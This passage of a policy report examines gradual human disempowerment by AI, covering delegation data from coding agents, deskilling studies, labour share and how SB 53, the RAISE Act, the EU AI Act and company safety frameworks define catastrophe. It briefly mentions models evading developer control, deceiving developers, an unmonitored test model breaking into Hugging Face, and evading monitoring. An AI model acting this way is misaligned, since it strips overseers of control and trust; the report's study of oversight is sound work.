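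Sharma and colleagues call the process in Kulveit and colleagues' paper more permanent and structural than the one they measured, but suggest how the two might be connected. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If those teams win business because they are faster, even though their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, economically important work could drift away from what people want. Testing this would require comparing such teams' work with that of people alone, which Sharma and colleagues did not do.

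### Approval in the moment and regret afterwards

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't explain all of the increase.

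People choose which conversations to rate, however, and their reasons may have changed. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 50 with potential for disempowerment and 300 complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model prevents 200 of those complaints, the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent, without anyone behaving differently in those 50. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Signs of actual disempowerment rose in the summer and then fell towards the end of the year.

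For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. When a transcript showed that the harm had happened, users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but those who had acted against their values, or made a judgement that didn't reflect them, gave much lower ones.

Nobody rated the same conversation both at the time and after acting on it, so the study can't show that people changed their minds. The low ratings also partly result from the method, because researchers used regret as one sign that an action went against a user's values.

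The users who approved of a conversation that had misled them clearly did not notice the problem. The users who expressed regret look more present-biased, since they got a difficult message written immediately and faced the consequences later. But a perfectly patient person can also regret advice that turns out badly. A better test would offer users a setting that stops Claude from writing personal messages for them. Present-biased users would turn it on in advance and turn it off when they had a message to write.

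If companies train chatbots to earn approval, these ratings could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing replies this way did not substantially raise or lower the share that were disempowering. The preference model therefore offered little protection against such replies, at least on these artificial prompts.

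### What users of coding agents hand over

Conversations with AI show little of how people hand over work to it. Better data come from agents, AI systems that can take actions such as running code or sending messages. Software development accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), so much of what is known concerns programmers and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

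New users let Claude Code run without approving its individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts that experience at roughly 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work that follows one prompt), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

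Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt. But people who distrust Claude may stop using it before they become experienced, which would make experience seem to increase trust more than it does. The product also asks for approval by default, so some users may take a while to find the setting that turns this off.

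Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, separating planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Claude also did more work per prompt for people who knew more about the task, typically taking 12 actions in expert sessions and five in novice sessions. People can therefore delegate extensively and still keep firm control over what gets done.

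That makes the 70 per cent figure one of the more useful numbers available, but it is a single average over seven months. If it fell to 40 per cent over the next few years for the same kinds of task, people would be giving up some of the choice of goals as well as the labour. The analysis also left out sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. Human influence over planning is likely to be weakest in those sessions.

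Delegation to AI isn't rising everywhere. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the share of conversations on Claude's website in which Claude worked largely on its own had fallen by 4 percentage points to 45 per cent in November 2025, while the share in which people worked with it had risen by 5 points to 52 per cent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, experienced chat users tend to collaborate with Claude instead of just giving it orders. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* found that they also attempt more valuable tasks and succeed more often.

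Product design also seems to affect how much people delegate. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained one human prompt. People gave Claude Code more freedom even when the same family of models did the work in both products. Some probably chose Claude Code because they wanted to delegate, but the comparison suggests that companies can raise or lower delegation without changing the AI.

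Data from outside Anthropic support the view that users stay involved, but they conflict with one of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic reported that Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, the reverse was true. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent and corrected it afterwards even more often. This involvement did not make their supervision effective, however. When people relied on the agent to write all the code, their changes introduced security vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes that people wrote alone.

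Users could apparently delegate much more to AI than they do. In January 2026, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a human would need. Still, Anthropic concludes that people give the models less freedom than the models could handle. People may be holding back deliberately or just be slow to change their habits. Either way, delegation could grow quickly without any new advance in AI.

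In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude made this estimate itself, with limited information about what happened after each action. The figure also doesn't show whether an organisation could stop relying on AI. An agency might be able to correct any single decision its AI makes and still have nobody who could do the work without it. People were less involved in complex work, taking some part in 67 per cent of actions on the most complex tasks and 87 per cent on the simplest.

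### Supervision at work

Employees outside the software industry are also moving from doing tasks to checking them. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on interviews at more than 20 companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. An investment firm planned to have AI draft proposals for new clients and staff correct them. An insurer wanted its field agents to review information gathered by AI instead of searching the manuals themselves. Armstrong and Shah compare such changes to a machinist's shift from operating a mill by hand to overseeing a computer-controlled one.

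People who supervise automated work can have more influence than the people who used to do it, or hardly any. Nuclear power operators have skilled, well-paid jobs, while people who mind factory machines often earn less. The interviews showed no consistent effect of AI on the skills jobs required, and companies differed greatly in how they used it. One company used a language model to sort customers' questions but answered them with pre-programmed replies, because it couldn't predict what the model would write. Managers who can make such choices still control what they delegate.

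Other changes in the study could make delegation harder to reverse. Companies became more likely to buy AI tools than to build them, so they had less reason to develop their own expertise. Vendors also added some AI features to software that companies already used, giving neither the companies nor their workers a choice about adopting them. A company can often change suppliers, but switching AI tools doesn't restore its ability to work without them.

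The companies were large and had agreed to discuss their experiments, so they may not be typical. Armstrong and Shah also don't report how often supervisors overruled the AI, which would be better evidence of influence than the supervisors' job descriptions.

At Anthropic, AI output has grown faster than the time people have to check it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If output doubled and they read no faster, reading would take the whole week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. This may be enough, since auditors also check samples rather than every transaction, but only if the samples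 catch the important problems.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for human input accounts for 80 per cent of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic. The agents evidently still need people, and Kulveit and colleagues regard this need as a source of human influence. But the delays cost money, and a competitor that removed the approval step would avoid them.

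Approval can also become a formality even when the rules stay the same. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that repeated approval requests may make people less attentive, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes ways to check whether approval has become a formality. An organisation can record how long people take to approve proposals and how often they edit or reject them. It can also plant proposals that contain serious errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and block those proposals before they do harm.

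Planted errors can show whether a low rejection rate means that the AI is usually right or that staff have stopped checking. Suppose officials approve 995 of every 1,000 recommendations from an AI system. If somebody adds 40 wrong recommendations and the officials catch 36, they are paying attention. If they catch only six, the AI is in practice making the decisions alone. The same paper recommends timing how long a person takes to regain competent control after an agent hands over a task, which comes close to testing whether the delegation can be reversed.

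### Personal agents

By late 2026, agents were no longer mainly for programmers. CBS News linked gradual disempowerment to a rush of new digital assistants, including Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

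Ten million accounts in six weeks is fast growth, but some account holders may have used the agent only once. The count also combines people who ask for restaurant suggestions with people who let an agent spend their money. To study influence, researchers would need to know how many users give their agent access to email and payments, how often they override its choices, and how easily those who disconnect it go back to doing its tasks themselves.

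Some agents make it hard for users to step in. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and rated their autonomy on a five-level scale, from the user making the decisions to the user only observing. Agents that operate a web browser rated in the top two levels. Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet gave users no way to take part while a task was running. Twelve of the 30 agents either did not let users monitor their usage or told them about it only when users reached a limit. The index came out in February, before Muse and Dots, so it does not cover them.

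For now, most people could disconnect a personal agent in a few minutes and do their own shopping. Disconnecting would become harder if, say, landlords began accepting applications only from agents. People could also lose influence collectively even if each kept full control of their own agent. If 10 million agents favoured the same shops, the company behind them would have great power over which shops survived. No single user would notice, because each could still overrule any purchase, and the pattern would be visible only in data on many users' purchases.

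### A study of skill loss among doctors

People can take work back from AI only if they can still do it. The best-known evidence that AI can weaken this ability is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

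The researchers compared colonoscopies that these doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

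Critics noted that the study was observational, so something other than AI may have changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, of Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 once those with AI were included. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more growths. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3 per cent, lower than before AI arrived. The patients or the workload may have changed, or the doctors may have lost skill and the AI made up for only part of the loss.

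If the doctors did lose skill, they lost it within three months, much faster than experienced staff retire. But the study did not include a later period without AI, so nobody knows whether or how quickly their detection rate would have recovered with practice. If it recovered quickly, hospitals could easily take the task back from the AI. Even a permanent loss of this skill might reduce doctors' and patients' influence only a little, provided that the AI worked well and the hospital could choose another supplier.

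### Hiring and labour's share of income

Some signs suggest that employers are starting to need fewer workers, which would reduce people's influence if it depends on the need for their labour. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior technical positions make up a smaller share of Anthropic's own hiring than before.

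A hiring slowdown attracts less attention than layoffs. If a department of 100 loses 10 per cent of its remaining staff each year and the company replaces none of them, 59 are left after five years, although the company has dismissed nobody. The applicants it would have hired don't know who they are, so they can't protest together. Having fewer junior staff now also means having fewer experienced people later to supervise the AI or do its work.

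AI may not have caused much of the slowdown so far. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites research by Morgan Frank of the University of Pittsburgh and others, who found that conditions for entry-level workers in jobs exposed to AI began to worsen in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly half of a 16 per cent decline had happened by June 2023. Frank and his co-authors blame higher interest rates and cuts at technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic. The timing makes their case persuasive for the early part of the decline, but it doesn't rule out that AI contributed to the rest.

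Labour's share of income, the part that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is a broader measure. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. In the American nonfarm business sector, labour's share was 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If the argument for gradual disempowerment is right, the share should keep falling. But it had been falling since the early 2000s, long before companies could replace office workers with chatbots, so a further fall would count as evidence only if AI made it faster than the earlier trend.

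The labour share is also an imperfect measure of influence. It counts a chief executive's salary as labour income and leaves out what workers earn from shares in their pension funds. It could fall while elections still worked well, or stay the same while AI took over most important decisions.

Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June report, and nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. Those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Claude users aren't typical workers, and enthusiasts probably delegate more to begin with. The heaviest delegators may each be right to be optimistic, since a worker who uses AI well can gain an advantage over colleagues even if employees as a group lose bargaining power.

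### What a measure of disempowerment would need

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy's output comes from AI, how far large companies rely on it for their main decisions, how much culture it creates, and how much lawmakers and courts use it. These measures would show how much people had delegated to AI. To show whether people were losing influence, researchers would also need baselines, measurements of whole institutions, and tests of whether people could take tasks back.

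Sharma and colleagues had no human baseline to compare their rates with. Friends, websites and horoscopes also mislead people and tell them what to do, and nobody knows whether they do so more or less often than once in 2,000 conversations. Baseline data for AI can also be lost. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers had to use rated ones to look for a trend.

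The company data also count sessions, users or actions, and an institution can change without any of these counts looking unusual. If 50 officials each let AI handle a different part of an appeal, each may remain in charge of a small task while no one understands how the office reaches its decisions. The table lists some data series that would be more informative.

| Measure, repeated every year | Evidence for a loss of influence | Evidence against it |
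|---|---|---|
| People's share of planning decisions in comparable tasks | It keeps falling, including for decisions about goals. | It stays near 70 per cent while agents do more of the execution. |
| Planted errors that human reviewers catch | They catch fewer as the volume of AI work grows. | They catch as many as before. |
| Time an office needs to resume its work without AI | It grows from days to years. | It stays short, or practice shortens it. |
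| Appeals to a human official that correct a wrong decision | Fewer succeed, although the AI makes as many errors. | Officials still correct most errors. |
| AI systems that institutions withdraw after serious failures | Withdrawals become rarer and slower. | Institutions continue to withdraw them promptly. |
| How far government policy follows public opinion | It follows less closely where labour's share of income falls fastest. | It follows as closely there as elsewhere. |

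The last row bears on whether democracy would survive if states no longer needed their citizens' work. Even a strong correlation between labour's share and policy would be hard to interpret, because inequality or a change of government could affect both. Organisations could directly measure what the other rows describe, and some of it could be studied in experiments.

Suppose a country plans to introduce AI in all 100 of its benefit offices. It could choose 50 at random to start in 2027 and have the rest start in 2029. Every year, each office would work for a week without AI, and researchers would compare speed, errors and successful appeals. If the early offices did worse in that week but caught up after a month of practice, they would have delegated work to AI without losing the ability to take it back. If they still hadn't caught up after a year of retraining, that would be strong evidence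 of lock-in. The comparison would have to start before 2029, because after that every office would have used AI.

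## What laws and company safety rules count as a catastrophe

Laws on the most capable AI models, and AI companies' own safety rules, already require developers to report certain dangers or hold back a model. Most of these rules describe a sudden event that kills people or destroys property, so a slow loss of human influence would rarely trigger them. If tests showed that benefit offices could no longer work without AI, for example, the rules would probably not require anyone to act.

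### The single incident in American state law

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing "catastrophic risk".

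The law's text, as given in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage of more than $1 billion. The definition also includes the words "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model", and in that incident the model must do one of three things:

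- give expert help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

It makes more sense to apply "a single incident" to deaths and injuries as well as property damage, though grammatically it could apply only to property damage. The list of behaviours depends on the same phrase, so if the phrase covered only property damage, the list would restrict only financial harm, and a model that contributed to 51 deaths in any way would count.

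Gradual disempowerment would meet no part of this test. Nobody has to die or lose property, the handovers to AI are lawful, and the AI does what its users want. Deleting the words "single incident" would therefore not bring gradual disempowerment under the law. SB 53 also regulates the companies that build AI models, but banks, ministries and other users make most of the decisions to delegate to AI.

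The law does cover some smaller events. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts if it causes even one injury, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test counts without any injury if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These incidents are useful warnings of a sudden takeover, but they concern only a developer's control over a model.

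SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the law covers. It has no such duty for "catastrophic risk", so legislators would have to revisit that definition on their own initiative.

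New York has copied this approach. Its governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment revised the definition to specify harm from a single incident. The original wording left more room to argue that separate harms could count together, though it was also about weapons and autonomous conduct by AI. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk. This makes compliance simpler for companies, but risks that fall outside California's definition also fall outside New York's.

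### A thousand small harms

Suppose an AI model, acting without supervision, steals $2 million from each of 1,000 businesses over three years. The total is $2 billion, twice the limit in SB 53. The table compares this with three other cases.

| What happens | Total harm | Does it count as catastrophic? | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised model steals $2 billion at once | $2 billion | Yes | Yes |
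| Unsupervised models commit 1,000 unrelated thefts of $2 million | $2 billion | No | No, unless a model also deceived its developer |
| Developers lose control of models on 1,000 unrelated occasions, each time injuring one person | 1,000 injuries | No | Yes, each time |
| 1,000 offices lawfully hand their decisions to AI | No deaths or lost property | No | No |

Much depends on the meaning of "single incident," which SB 53 doesn't define. If one flaw in a model caused all the thefts, a prosecutor could argue that they were one incident. That would be much harder to argue about 1,000 offices that each bought AI for their own reasons over ten years. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office that oversees New York's RAISE Act can adopt regulations to implement the law, so that office might be able to clarify the point there.

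From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines anonymous information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report could show the injuries in the third case rising from year to year, and legislators might respond. But no total would oblige anyone to act, and the report would leave out the small thefts and the lawful handovers.

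### How companies choose which risks to track

Companies can go further than the law. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for before it releases a model. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These thresholds are much higher than California's, but the definition does not require the harm to come from a single incident. It would allow OpenAI to count a hundred thousand thefts of $2 million each as $200 billion in damage.

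OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk meets five criteria. The table applies them to gradual disempowerment.

| Criterion | What it means | Does gradual disempowerment meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm. | Arguably. Kulveit and colleagues describe one, which critics dispute. |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's capabilities closely track the potential for harm. | Probably not, because the harm also depends on how widely people use AI. |
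| Severe | The harm could reach the numbers above. | Not if people lose influence while growing richer, but perhaps if they later lose their livelihoods. |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of 2021. | Probably. |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it. | Yes, if the loss becomes locked in. |

Severity and measurement are stronger obstacles than the last criterion, which a slow harm can meet if the outcome is permanent. OpenAI judges severity by deaths, injuries and financial losses, and a population could lose its say in government without an increase in any of them. OpenAI also tests models one at a time, and a model's score would be the same whether ten offices or ten million relied on it.

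The three tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One threshold for self-improvement shows that a company can write a rule about a trend rather than a single event. One way for a model to reach the "critical" level is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting several months. OpenAI could in principle define a similar threshold for human influence, such as a sustained fall in people's share of planning decisions.

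In April 2025, OpenAI dropped one slow risk, persuasion, from its safety framework. It had previously evaluated how well its models could persuade people, and recent models had already reached "medium" risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The LessWrong essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but argues that the company should still track it. This objection is reasonable, because society can hardly respond to a change in persuasive power if the companies able to measure it stop publishing results.

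In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its safety framework covers. The addition covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, possibly over many conversations. But the framework still concerns severe harm from one model's abilities.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, loosening some earlier requirements and introducing a safety roadmap, risk reports and a move towards outside review. Regular reports suit slow change better than a duty triggered by an incident. But Anthropic's reports cover dangers from its own models, such as sabotage by a misaligned model or help with weapons. To detect gradual disempowerment, the company would also have to report what its customers can no longer do without AI.

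### A broader definition in Europe

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and by its foreseeable effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a slow weakening of courts or elections could fit.

The EU's code of practice, which helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act, narrows the focus again to four risks that companies must always assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies must look for other risks too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties in Europe and California, covers the same four. Manipulation is back among the risks OpenAI must consider, but the company describes its approach as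 exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that definition, a country that can shut down any of its AI systems could still count as in control of them, even if doing so would stop its tax office, banks and hospitals from working the next day. Kulveit and colleagues worry about countries in this position.

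The AI Act also places duties on organisations that use AI, whether or not an incident has occurred. Those that use it for certain purposes, including hiring and deciding claims for public benefits, must assign competent people to oversee it and give them the power to override its decisions. This comes closer to protecting human influence than anything in SB 53, but it applies to each use of AI separately. A country could have such a supervisor in every office and still run out of people able to do the work themselves.

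Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. We would expect present-biased legislators to postpone a safeguard nine months before it takes effect, but careful ones might do the same if companies had no standards to follow. A further postponement after the standards were finished would be better evidence of procrastination. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so the Commission did not delay every part of the Act.

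### Why rules usually target events

Rules about events are easier to test and enforce than a rule against "losing influence" would be. A company can test whether its model helps a novice make a known pathogen. A court can establish whether a theft took place and how much money was taken, and SB 53 specifies who had to report it and by when. But if 1,000 offices buy AI from a dozen suppliers and ten years later nobody can do the work without it, it is hard to decide who should pay the fine.

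California's legislators evidently cared about this clarity. When the Department of Technology reviews which companies SB 53 covers, it must consider whether a company can tell, before training a model, if it will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A vague law would also give officials wide discretion over an industry, which might reduce people's influence.

Thresholds for dangerous capabilities can lead companies to take expensive precautions. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused training for about two weeks and required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable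 training runs, which uses roughly 20 per cent more computing. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and needed stronger safeguards.

The same episode exposed a weakness in monitoring: OpenAI had not been watching the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. Another weakness is that the company can change its own rules. In August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, which dated mostly from December 2023 and, it said, no longer suited its newest systems. The revision may well make the rules stricter, but a company that writes its own rules can also loosen them when they become expensive, and competition gives it good reason to.

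Rules can be just as clear when they cover an accumulation of small harms. Limits on radiation at work apply to a person's total dose over a year. Even if no single day's dose is dangerous, the employer must track the total and move the worker to other duties before it gets too high. Regulators can enforce this rule because they have a unit of measurement, a limit and a responsible employer. They would have to create all three for delegation to AI.

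### Monitoring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want societies to measure human influence and to limit AI's influence through regulation, taxes and cultural norms, according to The Decoder's *Study warns creeping AI development could lead to our gradual disempowerment*. People could use the measurements to tell when to tighten the limits, but only if somebody decides in advance which result leads to which action.

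Suppose a benefits agency has 100 offices, and every year each one tries to work for a week without AI. A law could forbid the agency to hand more kinds of decision over to AI while more than 20 offices fail this test. If failures rose from 5 in the first year to 9, 14, 18 and then 23, none of them would be a catastrophe, and each year's increase would be easy to excuse. But the ban would apply in the fifth year, and the head of the agency would have to bring failures back down to 20 or fewer before automating anything else.

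This rule can be tested and enforced, and one person is responsible for following it. The number 20 is somewhat arbitrary, like most legal limits. The agency should not run the test itself, because its managers would have an interest in passing. The rule also has to leave enough time for retraining. If retraining an office takes three years, a limit of 20 may take effect too late, because several more offices could fail before the first ones recover.

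Such a rule is harder to apply to a whole economy, which has no head of agency. A banking regulator could require every bank to show it can make loans without AI for a week, as regulators already require banks to show they can survive a financial shock. The test would identify a bank that had lost the ability, but the industry could still shift towards AI in ways that no bank's test would reveal. Somebody would also have to collect the results across the industry, and much of the necessary data on influence doesn't yet exist.

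California's existing yearly incident report could include the results of such tests, and its quarterly summaries could include the share of a developer's own decisions that AI makes. Either addition would need new legislation but not a new institution. A duty to report would cost little compared with a duty to keep trained staff, so it is the kind of safeguard that governments are most likely to adopt. On its own, however, reporting would help only people who had not noticed the change.

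### Limits on how capable AI may become

Some AI companies have begun to discuss limits on capability itself. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*. Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training.

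Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the loss is

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if there were two equally likely options.

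*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own unpublished code, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until people have become better at understanding and monitoring AI in some specific way (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, 2026).

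Loss falls smoothly as models improve, so the curve has no clear stopping point for developers. An agreed limit would set one, much as the rule for the benefits agency would. It would also depend less on foresight than OpenAI's existing thresholds, which cover only the dangerous capabilities someone has thought of beforehand.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's own index of capability:

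| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four and would have hit a limit first, but o3 was more capable. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models stronger.

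A cap might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that publicly downloadable reasoning models at a given perplexity had improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for the leading companies, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap left out.

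Companies could also game the number. According to oaoage, Kaplan warns that a company can change its loss by altering how it trains a model or formats the test. Even honest companies may get figures that aren't comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, the logarithms in the formula might add up to −1,200 for both. If one company divides the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses are 1.0 and 0.8. With a limit of 0.9, only the second company would have to stop.

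Measuring loss per character would solve that problem only if every company used the same text. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast the loss curves fall but not how low they are. A public test text would make the levels comparable, but a company could then train on it. An outside body could prevent this by keeping the text secret and running the test itself. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays mention no outside checks, while Kaplan's post discusses placing evaluators inside the companies.

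Anthropic would rather combine several measures. oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combination is harder to game than one number, but it gives companies more to argue about, which could make a common limit less definite. It would also need a rule for when the measures disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several metrics and quotes a METR researcher who thinks it is a better measure than computing power, because models now need less computing for the same results. SB 53 has the same weakness because it uses computing power to decide which models it covers.

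Both companies mainly worry about AI that improves itself or escapes human oversight. A capability limit would do less about gradual disempowerment, because people can delegate much more to the models they already have. In the delegation game, all ten firms would still delegate unless a cap kept each firm's gain below 0.5.

A limit would help more if companies set it before AI could replace most human labour, because people would then keep the influence they have from being needed. Altman and Brockman's phrase "relative to people" allows for such a limit. Applying it would require measuring what people can still do without AI as well as what AI can do, and perplexity measures only the AI.

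## The historical record of slow harms and of resistance to new technology

Most rules on AI prepare for a sudden disaster. American governments have long spent more on cleaning up after disasters than on preventing them. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and $195 million a year on preparing for them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) asked whether voters gave presidents any reason to spend more on preparation.

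### What voters reward

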